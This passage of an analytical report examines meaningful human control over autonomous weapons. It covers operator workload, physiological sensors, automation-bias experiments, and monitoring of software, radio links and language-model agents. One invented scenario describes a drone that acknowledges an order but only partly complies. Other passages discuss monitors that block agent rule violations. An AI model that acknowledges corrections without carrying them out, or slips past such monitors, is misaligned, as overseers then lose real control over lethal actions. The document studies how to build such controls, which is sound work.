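An operator who answers every flag can now spend at most 45 seconds on each. To save the other 15 seconds, the operator will probably cut short the end of the check, which covers the older image and the second source. A person still approves every target, but control has become nominal because all 80 of those approvals could be made without what the commander defined as a proper check.

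The operator could instead keep to 60 seconds and let 20 flags an hour go unanswered. If the system never treats silence as approval, the operator keeps control over every strike despite the overload, though the battery may miss some launchers. Too many flags force the operator to choose between checking properly and answering everything. An operator who is already behind is badly placed to make that choice, so the commander should make it beforehand and write it down with the other conditions.

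It might seem that any demand below 100% would do. The trouble is that flags don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each check takes the same time, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins:

average wait = check time × demand ÷ (2 × (1 − demand))

At 25% demand, the average flag waits 10 seconds for the operator's attention. At 50% it waits 30 seconds. At 80%, which still looks manageable, it waits 2 minutes, and as demand approaches 100% the wait grows without limit. Military vehicles also tend to travel in convoys, which makes waits longer than the formula suggests. If four vehicles come round a bend together, the last waits three minutes even when overall demand is low.

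The limit in the table is 50% because a launcher may be gone in three minutes, and an operator who knows this will be tempted to hurry. A commander whose targets stay put might reasonably accept 80%. In either case, the alarm would have to sound below the limit to leave time for someone to respond.

### Tracking and tracing

The conditions so far concern one operator and the equipment around that person. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a wider, two-part test. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) tries to make the test usable by engineers.

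The *tracking* condition is that the system's behaviour responds to human reasons, including moral ones. In the illustrative mission, the commander wants to spare the market. The system tracks that reason if it behaves differently once the market opens, for instance by withholding flags near the stalls or marking them for a second opinion. A system could obey every button press and still fail this test if its behaviour did not change when the market opened at noon.

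The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to be able to act, to know what the system can and can't do, and to understand that others may hold them morally responsible for what it does. Tracing can fail even while the machine performs flawlessly. For example, an untrained replacement could take over from the operator at a change of shift without any visible change in how the vehicle drives.

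Calvert derives nine principles from work on weapons, automated driving and surgery. He arranges the people and sub-systems around a machine on three levels, according to how close they are to it. Operators are "proximal", while designers, regulators and society are "distal". He thinks an earlier framework for weapons focused too much on the operator and left out other people who influence the system. The Patriot case supports this, since the people who chose such wide criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were not at the battery that night.

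Nobody can measure designers during a mission, but a computer can check the settings that result from their decisions. It can compare the software version, target criteria and permitted area with the approved ones. Calvert allows for "proximal updating", in which an operator improves with experience or a machine keeps learning while in use. Operator learning is welcome, but the software version matters because software that changes itself during the mission is no longer quite what the crew trained with, and the limits in the table were set for the old version.

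Much of tracing can therefore be checked during the mission by confirming that a named and qualified person is logged in, has authority over the strike and has a working link. That person's understanding of their moral position can't be checked this way, so it has to be addressed beforehand in training and briefing.

Tracking, too, can be only partly monitored. A monitor can confirm that the drones have stayed inside their area, that they carried out the last order, and that flags near the market stopped at noon, because somebody turned those reasons into rules. Calvert's version of the condition also covers what people would find acceptable but have never spelled out. Suppose a funeral procession of flatbed lorries comes down the road. No one wrote a rule about funerals, so no reading would go out of range, and the mission would depend on an operator with enough spare time to wonder why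 the lorries are moving so slowly. This is another reason for the slack in the workload limit.

Calvert and colleagues developed a method for scoring tracing in automated driving. They break the system down into the driver, the vehicle and the surrounding traffic, and rate how far each person involved could exert meaningful control. Such a score might help a buyer compare two designs. It is less suitable for monitoring a mission, partly because a single figure can hide the one condition that has just failed, and partly because it doesn't measure whether the machine is tracking anybody's reasons.

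A more promising idea for military planners, which Calvert reports from earlier work by Amoroso and Tamburrini, is to write the rules as if-then statements. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and the way the weapon will perform its task. The "then" part states the human control those circumstances require. In the illustrative mission, one rule might be that if a flagged vehicle is on the open road, one operator may confirm it. Another might be that if the vehicle is within 300 metres of the market, a second person must confirm it too. Such rules partly answer the usual defence of words like "appropriate", that the right amount of control varies with the circumstances, because planners can use them to write down how it varies.

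### Can a number stand for a moral judgement?

An obvious objection is that a table of limits replaces judgement with a checklist and lets everyone feel better about the result. Whether to fire at a vehicle beside a market is a moral question, and a person could spend exactly 60 seconds on it, with up-to-date images and a perfect link, and still decide callously or stupidly.

The first half of the objection is true, but the table only needs its conditions to be necessary for control, not sufficient. If an operator can't exercise control without time to check, then a lack of time shows that control is missing, but having enough time doesn't show that the operator is in control. So an unmet condition can give a commander grounds to stop or change the mission, but meeting the conditions can never show that a strike is right.

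A stronger version of the objection is that the numbers aren't strictly necessary either. An experienced operator may see in 10 seconds that a flagged vehicle is a crane lorry, and skipping the other 50 seconds does no harm. If half the flags were that easy, the average check would take 35 seconds, and checks on the busy road would take 78% of the operator's time instead of 133%. This objection seems right, so the 60 seconds should apply to confirmations, where a mistake may kill someone, and planners should calculate demand from the times crews actually take. Even then the limit will sometimes be wrong for a particular person and vehicle, because any rule about when to stop trusting the arrangement has to err towards being too strict or too lenient.

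People will also adapt to the limits. If the software won't accept a confirmation in under 60 seconds, a tired operator can wait out the minute while looking at something else, and the log will record a proper check. A commander who suspects this would have to find out what the operator did during that minute, for example whether the older image was ever on the screen.

Leaving out the numbers also causes problems, which people who raise this objection tend to overlook. If a rule requires only appropriate judgement, an operator who has 45 seconds per target has no agreed basis for saying that this is too little, and a commander who wants more targets has no figure to overrule. Once 60 seconds is written down, someone has to decide to reduce it to 45 and can be asked to explain why. People still exercise moral judgement when they choose the 60 seconds and each time they confirm a target.

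For the same reason, a display built on these conditions probably shouldn't have a green light. It can warn the operator that a condition has failed, but when none has, it can accurately show only that it has detected no reason to stop.

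## Measuring the operator

Researchers assess whether an operator has taken in what is on the screen by looking at the operator's physical responses, answers to questions, or use of the system.

Operator monitoring mostly aims to measure workload and situation awareness. Workload is how much of a person's mental capacity the current tasks take up. Situation awareness is the person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The two don't always go together, since an operator may lose track of the road entirely when there is little to do, or know exactly what is on it while very busy.

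### Body signals and their delays

The heart is the easiest organ to monitor. A chest strap records each beat, and software calculates the heart rate and the heart-rate variability, which is how much the time between beats varies. Mental effort tends to raise the rate and reduce the variability. Variability reacts slowly because it is calculated over many beats. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, used the last 100 beats. At 75 beats a minute, that takes 80 seconds, long enough for an operator to confirm a target and see it struck.

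Skin sensors detect sweat, which changes the skin's electrical conductivity within a few seconds of a stressful event. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes volunteers who wore heart and skin sensors while directing a swarm of robots through a language model. Their signs of stress rose when a plan failed and they had to ask the model for another.

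There are two common ways to measure brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up voltages on the scalp within milliseconds, and analysts measure the signal's strength in different frequency bands. However, a clenched jaw can drown out the signal. The other method shines near-infrared light through the forehead to measure how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, but the change takes several seconds to build up.

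An eye tracker records where a person looks and how wide the pupils are. Mental effort widens the pupils in about a second, but they also widen when the screen goes dark. Speech also changes in rate, pitch and loudness under load, but it can't be measured when the operator works in silence.

### Workload estimates from a real swarm

Few researchers have tried these sensors on people commanding real drones. One attempt took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, during the last field exercise of OFFSET, a DARPA programme on urban drone swarms. One person in a virtual-reality headset directed the whole swarm, which on the main days had 81 to 93 real drones and ground robots and at least 30 simulated ones. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on two such commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the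 system.

The commanders wore a chest strap and a microphone, and a meter on the table measured noise. For each signal, software took 30 seconds of data and calculated the average, the spread and whether the signal was rising or falling. Small neural networks turned these figures into separate estimates of mental, physical, listening and speaking workload. These estimates added up to a score out of 100 every five seconds, with 60 or more counting as overload and 25 or less as underload. The researchers computed the scores from recordings, so nobody could act on them during the exercise.

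The score reached overload in 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3%, and never fell to underload. The peaks coincided with specific events. On the day important visitors came to watch, one commander launched as many vehicles as possible, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were overloads. The longest unbroken overload came the next day and lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, while the communications network kept failing.

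The researchers concluded that one person can direct 100 robots on real missions. For control over strikes, though, those four minutes matter more than the 3%, because overload seems to come when something has gone wrong, which is also when a commander is most likely to need to decide carefully.

The scores are also less reliable than 12,181 data points might suggest. Watching the swarm was probably the largest part of the job, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average visual workload from a model of a different task. The noise meter malfunctioned on every shift, and they replaced the bad readings with random values resembling the good ones. Stress also distorted the results. One commander got a physical workload score of 61 at a moment of high stress, despite not exerting themselves physically. Just before the launch on the visitors' day, the same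 commander rated their overall workload at about 32 out of 100 while the algorithm put it at 54, and the exercise provided no way to tell which was right.

The other commander remembered feeling "red lined" during an early shift that mixed real and simulated drones. The shift was so hard because the commander had to take over from the software and pick out the simulated drones by hand. The software could assign either kind to a task, and a wrong choice might have endangered the safety crew. In The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*, Adams describes the work as a first step rather than "a final solution".

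### What a classifier learns from pupils and heartbeats

Rauffet's group could check its sensors more closely because it used a simulator. Twenty-two young men with scientific training and video-game experience each spent 20 minutes directing simulated drones to find and neutralise hidden vehicles. The task was easy for half the time and hard for the other half. Pupil size changed with the difficulty, but heart-rate variability did not.

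The group then used both signals from 17 participants to train software to recognise mental effort. On four people whose data was not used in training, the best version distinguished low effort from high 83% of the time, and was right 61% of the time when there were three levels. Training it on each person's own data raised those figures to 91% and 78%, so calibrating the software for each operator helps a good deal. But the two-level result ranged from 63% for one person to 100% for another. The test data also came from the same short session as the training data, so the results don't show that a calibration would still work on a different day.

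The 83% also overstates how well the software recognised low effort. It identified 96% of the high-effort moments but only 55% of the low-effort ones. If an operator had 50 minutes of low effort, software with those rates would wrongly report high effort for about 23 of them.

A more basic problem is that Rauffet labelled the training data by how difficult the task was at each moment, using the number of targets and messages waiting and how widely the targets were scattered. A computer running the mission already has that information. Measuring pupils is useful only if it shows how a particular person is coping, and the evidence for that was modest. The software's classifications had a correlation of 0.42 with the participants' own ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

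Rauffet kept the lighting constant and the chair fixed, which armies can't do in the field. In *Measuring the Cognitive Load on the Soldier*, a March 2025 report from NATO's HFM-319 group, Hollands, Albentosa and colleagues found little research on soldiers who move around a lot. They write that large exercises with much movement are a significant challenge for existing measures, but that most measures are usable indoors with moderate movement or less. The measures are therefore more likely to work for a drone operator at a desk than for one using a tablet in the field. They recommend combining body signals, questionnaires and performance measures, and warn that these will sometimes give conflicting results.

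Measuring soldiers' mental load in the field has long been difficult, partly because they move. An undated article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, quotes a member of a US Army programme who points out that doctors ask ultrasound patients to keep still, "but you can't tell soldiers to do that". Heat also interferes, since it raises the pulse and makes people sweat regardless of mental effort. The Government of Canada's *Future soldier technologies* (2020) reports that Canadian defence scientists were running field trials to validate measures of mental load. *Cyber-Secure Wearable, Ultra-Low-Power Networked Sensors for Soldier Health Monitoring* (2026), from a European project called CAPSARII, still reports a lack of suitable standards for validating the signal quality of such sensors.

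### Asking the operator

Questionnaires avoid some of these problems. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate a task they have just finished for mental demand, time pressure, effort and other factors. People can answer shorter scales during the task. Rauffet's participants saw one on their screens every 90 seconds, and the OFFSET experimenter asked the commander for seven quick ratings about every ten minutes. On the shift with the failing network, a distraction prevented the only round of questions due at a moment of high workload. This is likely to happen often, because someone busy enough to need help has no time for a questionnaire.

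The standard test of situation awareness is the freeze probe, in which an experimenter stops the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator what is going on. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) used it with an aircraft simulator in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*. Some questions tested perception, such as whether a certain fuel pump was on. Others tested comprehension, such as whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling, which people could work out only by combining the states of several pumps. Others tested projection, such as whether the tank would fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds. In the illustrative mission, the equivalents might be whether there is a vehicle at the bend, whether it is a launcher or a crane lorry, and whether the market will be open when the shell lands.

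These are the right questions, but asking them means blanking the operator's screens, which nobody can do while a battery is waiting to fire. The questions may also teach operators what to watch for next. Scoring the reports that soldiers already send to headquarters would interrupt them less. *Cognitive Load and Situation Awareness for Soldiers* (2019) describes an experiment that did this with soldiers who received messages by voice or text at a fast or slow rate. In a real mission, however, whoever scored the reports would have to know the true situation.

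### Can sensors detect understanding?

Smith and colleagues tested whether body signals could replace the freeze probe. They fitted 31 people with six kinds of sensor, covering the brain, eyes, heart, breathing and skin. Each person flew the simulator for 24 minutes and answered 18 yes-or-no questions at each of twelve stops. The researchers then tried to predict the scores from the signals. They measured success by the share of the variation in scores that a model predicted in data it had not seen. A result of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

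The main models scored 0.14 for perception, 0.26 for projection and 0.00 for comprehension. Predicting from each of the six sensors separately and then combining the predictions raised comprehension to 0.29 and the total score to 0.41. EEG and eye tracking alone did about as well, with 0.48 for the total.

The signals contain some information. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random and repeated the analysis 50 times, no shuffled version did as well as the real one. But Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions may not yet be good enough to act on in real time. The results probably also overstate the models' accuracy a little, because the models had already seen other data from the same people, and because each score was an average over three consecutive trials, so neighbouring scores overlapped. Three trials last about six minutes, so if an operator lost concentration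 for 30 seconds and confirmed a crane lorry, the average would hardly change.

*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) reports on a narrower use of EEG, in which researchers recorded the brain activity of people in virtual-reality drone teams while an AI gave them deceptive guidance. They think an early visual response in the brain could be used to detect in real time when an operator is resisting bad guidance. The software would need to be calibrated to each pilot, and building a real-time version is still the next step.

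### Why a calm operator may have less control

The measures so far have mostly concerned operators with too much to do. *Studying cognitive load in defence* describes how more data can overload people, while more automation can leave them with so little to do that their vigilance declines. Automation bias is a separate problem because it can affect people whether they are busy or idle.

| State | Likely body signs | Likely behaviour | What might help |
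|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Fast pulse, wide pupils | Flags pile up; the operator cuts checks short | Take tasks away or slow the flow of flags |
| Boredom | Low arousal, wandering gaze | Slow reactions, missed flags | Give tasks back or change the operator |
| Automation bias | Possibly none | Quick agreement with the evidence unopened | Have the operator judge the image before seeing the software's answer |

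Misdiagnosing an operator's problem can make things worse. Handing the steering to an autopilot relieves an overloaded operator, but it takes away one of the few things keeping a bored operator awake. It doesn't help an operator who already has plenty of time and isn't using it.

Suppose two operators in the illustrative mission each receive 20 flags in an hour. The calm one has a resting pulse, confirms all 20 after about 15 seconds each, and opens the older image only twice. The strained one has a fast pulse and wide pupils, takes about 70 seconds over each flag, opens the older image nearly every time, and rejects four. A workload monitor would raise concern about the strained operator, who is making informed choices and may only need a rest. The calm operator's 20 straight approvals are weak evidence of poor checking, since the share of false flags depends on the traffic, but the 18 unopened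 images are stronger evidence.

Better software may produce more operators like the calm one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review reporting that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. The operator learns that checking rarely finds an error.

### Experiments on automation bias

Kahn and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on automation bias with a military group. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft. In most trials they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the advice was wrong. The study compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people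 of a similar age from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

On the easier trials, where the picture showed enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that the cadets switched 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

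Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would suggest that too little trust is a much bigger problem than too much. That figure is doubtful. The cadets completed 1,180 easier trials in total, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so about 524 trials should have included its advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516. Their count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, and keeping a right answer in those trials doesn't mean rejecting the AI's advice.

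The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Training may explain this difference, but so might the three years between the surveys, during which many people got used to AI. The cadets were also answering a survey for a little course credit, not working a long shift. The experiment didn't cover errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system raised no alert, such as an operator overlooking a clinic that the software didn't mark.

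Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for tests like this. On one scored from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59, although the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often. Beliefs about AI did not significantly predict who would follow its advice.

Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, doubt that giving people better information about a machine will be enough to make trust work in the long run. They want to assess the machine's "responsivity", its ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully as the situation changes. Evaluators would check, for example, whether it warns the operator in good time that it can't do a task, and whether it detects that the operator has missed a signal. Chiou and Lee have five draft criteria, which they haven't yet tested with participants. Their approach is still a useful corrective to measuring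 only the operator, whose trust may be falling for the good reason that the software has become worse.

### Watching the work instead

The surest way to measure automation bias is to give people advice known to be wrong, which is acceptable in an experiment but would be reckless with live artillery. During a mission, the best evidence is probably a record of the operator's actions. The system can log how long each review takes, how many flags the operator approves or overrides, and which images and sources the operator opens before deciding. It can collect these data as the operator works, without electrodes.

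These records can also be compared directly with what the commander asked for. If a proper check includes the older image, then a confirmation without it was not a proper check, regardless of the operator's pulse. Rauffet's simulator study gives this approach some support. It compared what participants did each second with the strategies they had been told to use. When participants under pressure dropped some of the prescribed steps to set their own priorities, their performance fell significantly but the body measures did not change significantly, which suggests that a heart monitor would not have detected the shortcut.

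Behaviour can be ambiguous too. Experts can be quick without being careless, so a supervisor should compare operators with their own record in trials and give more weight to skipped steps than to speed. An image can also be open without anyone looking at it. An eye tracker would help, and this use is simpler than estimating mental effort because it only has to show whether the operator's eyes reached the image.

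The best argument for keeping some body sensors is that an operator's behaviour may change too late to warn of overload. The National Academies point out that measuring task performance would be nearly enough if nobody needed to predict when people will exceed their limits. People can often keep up their performance for a while by trying harder, so a rising pulse during an hour of perfect checks might give a commander time to find a second operator. Body signals are therefore worth using as an early hint of overload, but a normal reading should never count as evidence that the operator is in control.

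### Who gets to see the data

A heart trace can reveal illness, poor sleep or fear. An enemy who intercepted the readings from a whole unit could learn that it was exhausted. Soldiers might also reasonably worry about how their own side would use the readings. A commander could use them to decide promotions, or an investigator could use them to argue that the operator had panicked during a strike that went wrong. Researchers seem to have paid little attention to what soldiers think about this.

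The safeguards that engineers propose mainly protect against outsiders. *The CAPSARII Approach to Cyber-Secure Wearable, Ultra-Low-Power Networked Sensors* (2026) proposes efficient encryption and strong authentication so that only authorised people can read the data, but this leaves open who should be authorised. The project's later paper describes a shared, hierarchical display for data on individual soldiers and entire battalions, which could let many superiors see one soldier's pulse.

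Chiou and Lee include privacy protections among the things that would make a person willing to work with a machine. Privacy also matters for a practical reason: an operator who thinks a stress reading could end their career has a strong reason to loosen the chest strap that measures it. An armed force could reduce that fear by processing the signals on the device, passing on only a warning that the operator may need help, and deleting the raw data after the mission. It could also ban the use of the data in appraisals.

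The log of reviews and approvals has to be treated differently, since investigators may need to know months later how long an operator looked at a target and what was on the screen. But it records official acts, which a commander already has good reason to inspect, and it is enough for most of the monitoring without heartbeat data.

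## Monitoring the machine and the link, and deciding when to raise the alarm

An operator who checks every flag properly can still have little control if the software no longer recognises what its cameras show or the stop order no longer reaches the battery. So a monitor has to cover the machine and the radio link as well as the person. Someone also has to decide which readings justify interrupting a mission, and that is harder than taking the readings.

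### What software can detect about itself

Image-recognition software tends to do worse on images unlike the ones it was trained on, and its ordinary output doesn't show when this is happening. For example, software that sorts vehicles into "launcher" and "other" will put a combine harvester in one of those two categories even if its training images contained no harvesters.

Engineers can add a test for unfamiliar images. Before the mission, they run the training images through the network and store the list of numbers it computes for each one just before it gives an answer. Similar images produce similar lists. During the mission, a small program measures how far the list for each new image lies from the nearest stored ones. If that distance is greater than it was for 99% of ordinary images in the trials, the program marks the image as unfamiliar. At 80 flags an hour, the program would also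 mark an ordinary image about every 75 minutes. The test may mark images that do no harm, such as those with dust on the lens, and miss some that cause mistakes, such as one of a crane lorry that closely resembles a launcher.

Most such software also gives each flag a confidence score. A score of 90% is reliable if about 90 of every 100 flags that receive it are correct. During a mission, a program can take the last 20 flags that scored about 90% and count how many the operator confirmed. If the operator confirmed 12 rather than about 18, the scores are probably unreliable, because chance alone would produce a shortfall that large less than once in a thousand batches. As with the share of rejected flags, the cause may only be the traffic, but either way the operator should stop relying on the score.

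But this count will make the software seem better than it is if the operator confirms everything without looking. Engineers can avoid this problem by running several separately trained networks on the same image and treating disagreement as a warning. This won't help if all the networks learned from the same pictures and make the same mistake about crane lorries.

Operating limits are easier to monitor, because a computer only has to compare instrument readings with a list. The Goalkeeper, a naval gun from the defence company Thales, can fire at incoming missiles without a human command. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, its autonomous mode is only for use against fast incoming missiles in open waters, where falling debris does less harm and targets are easy to identify. A ship's navigation system can show whether it is in open water, and its radar can measure how fast an object is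 approaching. Neither instrument can show who is aboard the object, but the limits work because few harmless objects fly at a warship at that speed far out at sea. In a busy harbour, the gun would still function, but these reasons for trusting it would no longer apply.

The same researchers use the term "moral operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system behaves in a morally acceptable way. Some systems may have no such conditions, which amounts to a ban on them. For others, the conditions are hard to write down. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that makers of self-driving cars can list weather, road types and speeds in advance, whereas military command takes place in a contested environment where such a list is hard to make. An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose.

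A computer can detect that a drone has departed from its plan by comparing its position, speed and camera direction with the planned ones, with some tolerance for wind. New orders are harder to check, because a machine can acknowledge an order and hardly change its behaviour. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes dividing the actual change by the change the operator wanted. In its invented scenario, a commander tells surveillance drones to disregard a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, which gives a ratio of 0.4, and Sahoo would require at least 0.6 for a correction of that size. The ratio is useful when someone can put a number on the intended change, but it wouldn't help much with an order to be more careful near a market.

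### Slow, jammed and lost links

To monitor a radio link, each end sends the other a numbered, time-stamped test message and times the reply. A late reply means the link is slow. If no reply comes, the link may be down, and the receiver's other readings may indicate why. When a drone flies behind a hill, the signal weakens but the background noise stays about the same. Jamming usually raises the noise sharply while readable messages disappear. The diagnosis is often uncertain because interference from a friendly transmitter can look like jamming.

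A link can also fail in one direction. The operator may still receive clear video, with no sign of a problem, when stop orders no longer reach the machine. Or the video may freeze on an empty road. The monitor should therefore test the route that stop orders take and compare each image's time stamp with the clock.

In the illustrative mission, the operator's computer sends the battery a test message every 30 seconds and waits 5 seconds for a reply. If the link fails just after a successful test, the monitor takes 35 seconds to detect the failure. A single lost message often doesn't mean the link has failed, so engineers might prefer to wait for a second one, which increases the delay to 65 seconds. A battery can fire several rounds in that time. The commander could avoid most of this danger by requiring a new acknowledgement immediately before the battery fires.

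Even with a working link, the operator's information about the machine may be out of date. Sahoo therefore also measures the time since the last confirmed summary of each drone's state, which is due every 15 minutes in the scenario. When machines pass work to one another, there are also failures between them to record. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of methods for validating AI agents, lists lost messages, conflicting instructions and handovers that time out.

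### A simple monitor over a complex controller

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A voice in the cockpit warned of the altitude, and the instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. Then software called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce runtime assurance.

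Runtime assurance puts a simple monitor between the controls and the machine. The monitor lets commands through unless one would lead to a breach of a safety rule, in which case it substitutes a safe command or switches to a backup controller. The commands may come from a person, as in the F-16, or from software too complex to verify. Engineers only have to verify the monitor and the backup, and don't have to repeat the work each time someone updates the complex software. The Boeing 777 works on a similar principle. According to *Certified Control* (2021), its main controller runs alongside a second one that uses the control laws of the older 747 and keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

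The monitor has to act before the machine reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall, so it hasn't yet broken the rule, but no brakes can save it. Suppose one of the illustrative drones must not leave its area, flies at 20 metres a second, slows by 4 metres a second every second when it brakes, and takes a second to react. The distance it needs is:

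speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 20 + 50 = 70 metres

The monitor must therefore take over at least 70 metres inside the boundary. At 30 metres a second it would need about 143 metres, so a fixed margin of 70 would be too short.

The evidence for Auto GCAS is unusually good. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 103 test flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the totals at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Researchers have since loosened the requirements for the backup. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe.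 In one of their case studies, neural networks keep groups of F-16s from colliding even though the controllers sometimes issue unsafe commands.

Runtime assurance needs a safety rule that instruments can check and a fallback that is clearly safer. Keeping an aircraft from hitting the ground meets both requirements, but identifying a launcher meets neither. No instrument measures whether a vehicle is a launcher or a lorry, and holding fire protects the driver if it is a lorry but leaves soldiers exposed if it is a launcher. A simple monitor can keep a weapon inside its area and time window and block a shot when the link is down, but it can't check whether the operator has chosen the right vehicle.

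### When the machine is a language-model agent

The methods so far assume that engineers can describe normal behaviour. In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) argue that this assumption does not hold for foundation models, such as large language models, which learn from vast datasets and can take on many kinds of task. They give five reasons why supervisory control, with a person on the loop, suits these models poorly. The models process too much data too quickly for a person to follow. They are bad at recognising and reporting tasks that are beyond them. They don't always respond to the same request in the same way, so a supervisor can't be sure what abnormal behaviour looks like. A display that showed everything relevant would overwhelm the supervisor. Finally, people who have little influence over results tend to lose their sense of agency and disengage morally.

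The lack of a clear norm is the most serious of these problems for a monitor, because an alarm has to signal a departure from some norm. Tsamados and colleagues recommend teaming, in which people and machines exchange roles and report their limits to each other as they work. This might keep people more engaged. But Tsamados and colleagues also say these systems lack the ability to report when a task is beyond them, so an outside monitor would still be necessary.

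The question has since become practical. Richard and colleagues report that in June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence continuously and present options to commanders. An agent here is a language model with tools, a memory and some freedom to choose its next step. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that nobody can oversee such agents in real time when they combine battlefield data, because they make too many decisions and any oversight would have to go through another AI that also interprets its inputs.

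Recent engineering work suggests that this is too pessimistic about enforcing rules but probably right about judgement. *GURU* (2026) applies the F-16 idea to agents, using a rules engine to determine when a verified program takes over from a learned one. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for an agent that plans medical evacuations. In one example, the agent obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and later amends the cargo list, where a free-text note mentions ammunition. Each step looks acceptable alone, but carrying ammunition under the medical marking would misuse it. The monitor keeps a record of earlier steps, tries each new one on a copy of the mission data, and blocks it if the result breaks a rule. It also shows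 the operator which rule would be broken.

In tests on 400 simulated missions, a scripted planner that had no information about the rules on sharing casualty records broke them in 77% of missions without the monitor. With the monitor there were no violations, but successful deliveries of the record fell from 100% to 85% because no permitted hospital was within reach in the remaining missions. A much smaller test with a real language model also produced no violations under the monitor, but the monitor refused an average of 4.6 steps per mission even when nobody was trying to mislead the model. The protection also depends on every consequential action passing through the monitor and on the agent being unable to issue its own permissions.

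That design does not show whether the agent has understood the battlefield. To check this, Richard and colleagues suggest looking for changes in the agent's behaviour. Testers run the agent many times on the same task, with the same software, tools and starting memory, to find out how much its behaviour normally varies. If an agent consulted between 6 and 11 sources in each of 50 trial runs (an invented example), a live recommendation made after consulting only 2 deserves attention. An agent with a memory can change over a mission without a software update, so testers could also keep a frozen copy of the approved version, give it a sample of the live inputs and compare its answers with the live agent's.

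A difference between the two doesn't show which is right. Richard and colleagues note that an agent reordering targets because of new intelligence looks the same from outside as one that has misread the commander's intent. A partial remedy is to limit how long an agent works without supervision. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, recommends this because an agent's errors can accumulate over a long series of actions.

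### Combining the readings

A monitor may have a dozen readings on the operator, the software and the link. The simplest way to combine them is with fixed rules that sound the alarm when any one condition fails. Another is a weighted score, which counts the more important readings more heavily. A third is a statistical model trained on past missions to recognize which combinations of readings came before trouble.

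| Method | Can the operator see why it fired? | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes, the alarm can name the condition | Misses problems that no rule covers; may fire on trivia |
| Weighted score | Partly, if the display shows each reading | Several good readings hide one failure |
| Learned model | Often not | Works less well in situations unlike its training data |
| Language model as judge | It offers reasons, which may be wrong | Gives unstable verdicts; enemies can influence it |

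Sahoo proposes a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of control and sets it equal to the lowest of six measures. The score therefore works more like a set of rules than an average, which seems right. With equal weights, five perfect readings and a dead link would average 0.83, and Sahoo counts anything above 0.8 as normal. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibrating against real data, so the limits are provisional. Weighted scores are more useful for combining several weak signs of the same problem, such as a fast pulse, slower replies and a growing queue of flags.

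Rules are transparent but not always accurate. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor with several layers of simple checks. One layer was right 85% of the time when it stopped an agent from answering. Another was right only 24% of the time, worse than stopping the agent at random, partly because it counted list numbers and parts of dates as figures in the answer. The monitor also did not detect tool requests that were correctly formatted but wrong.

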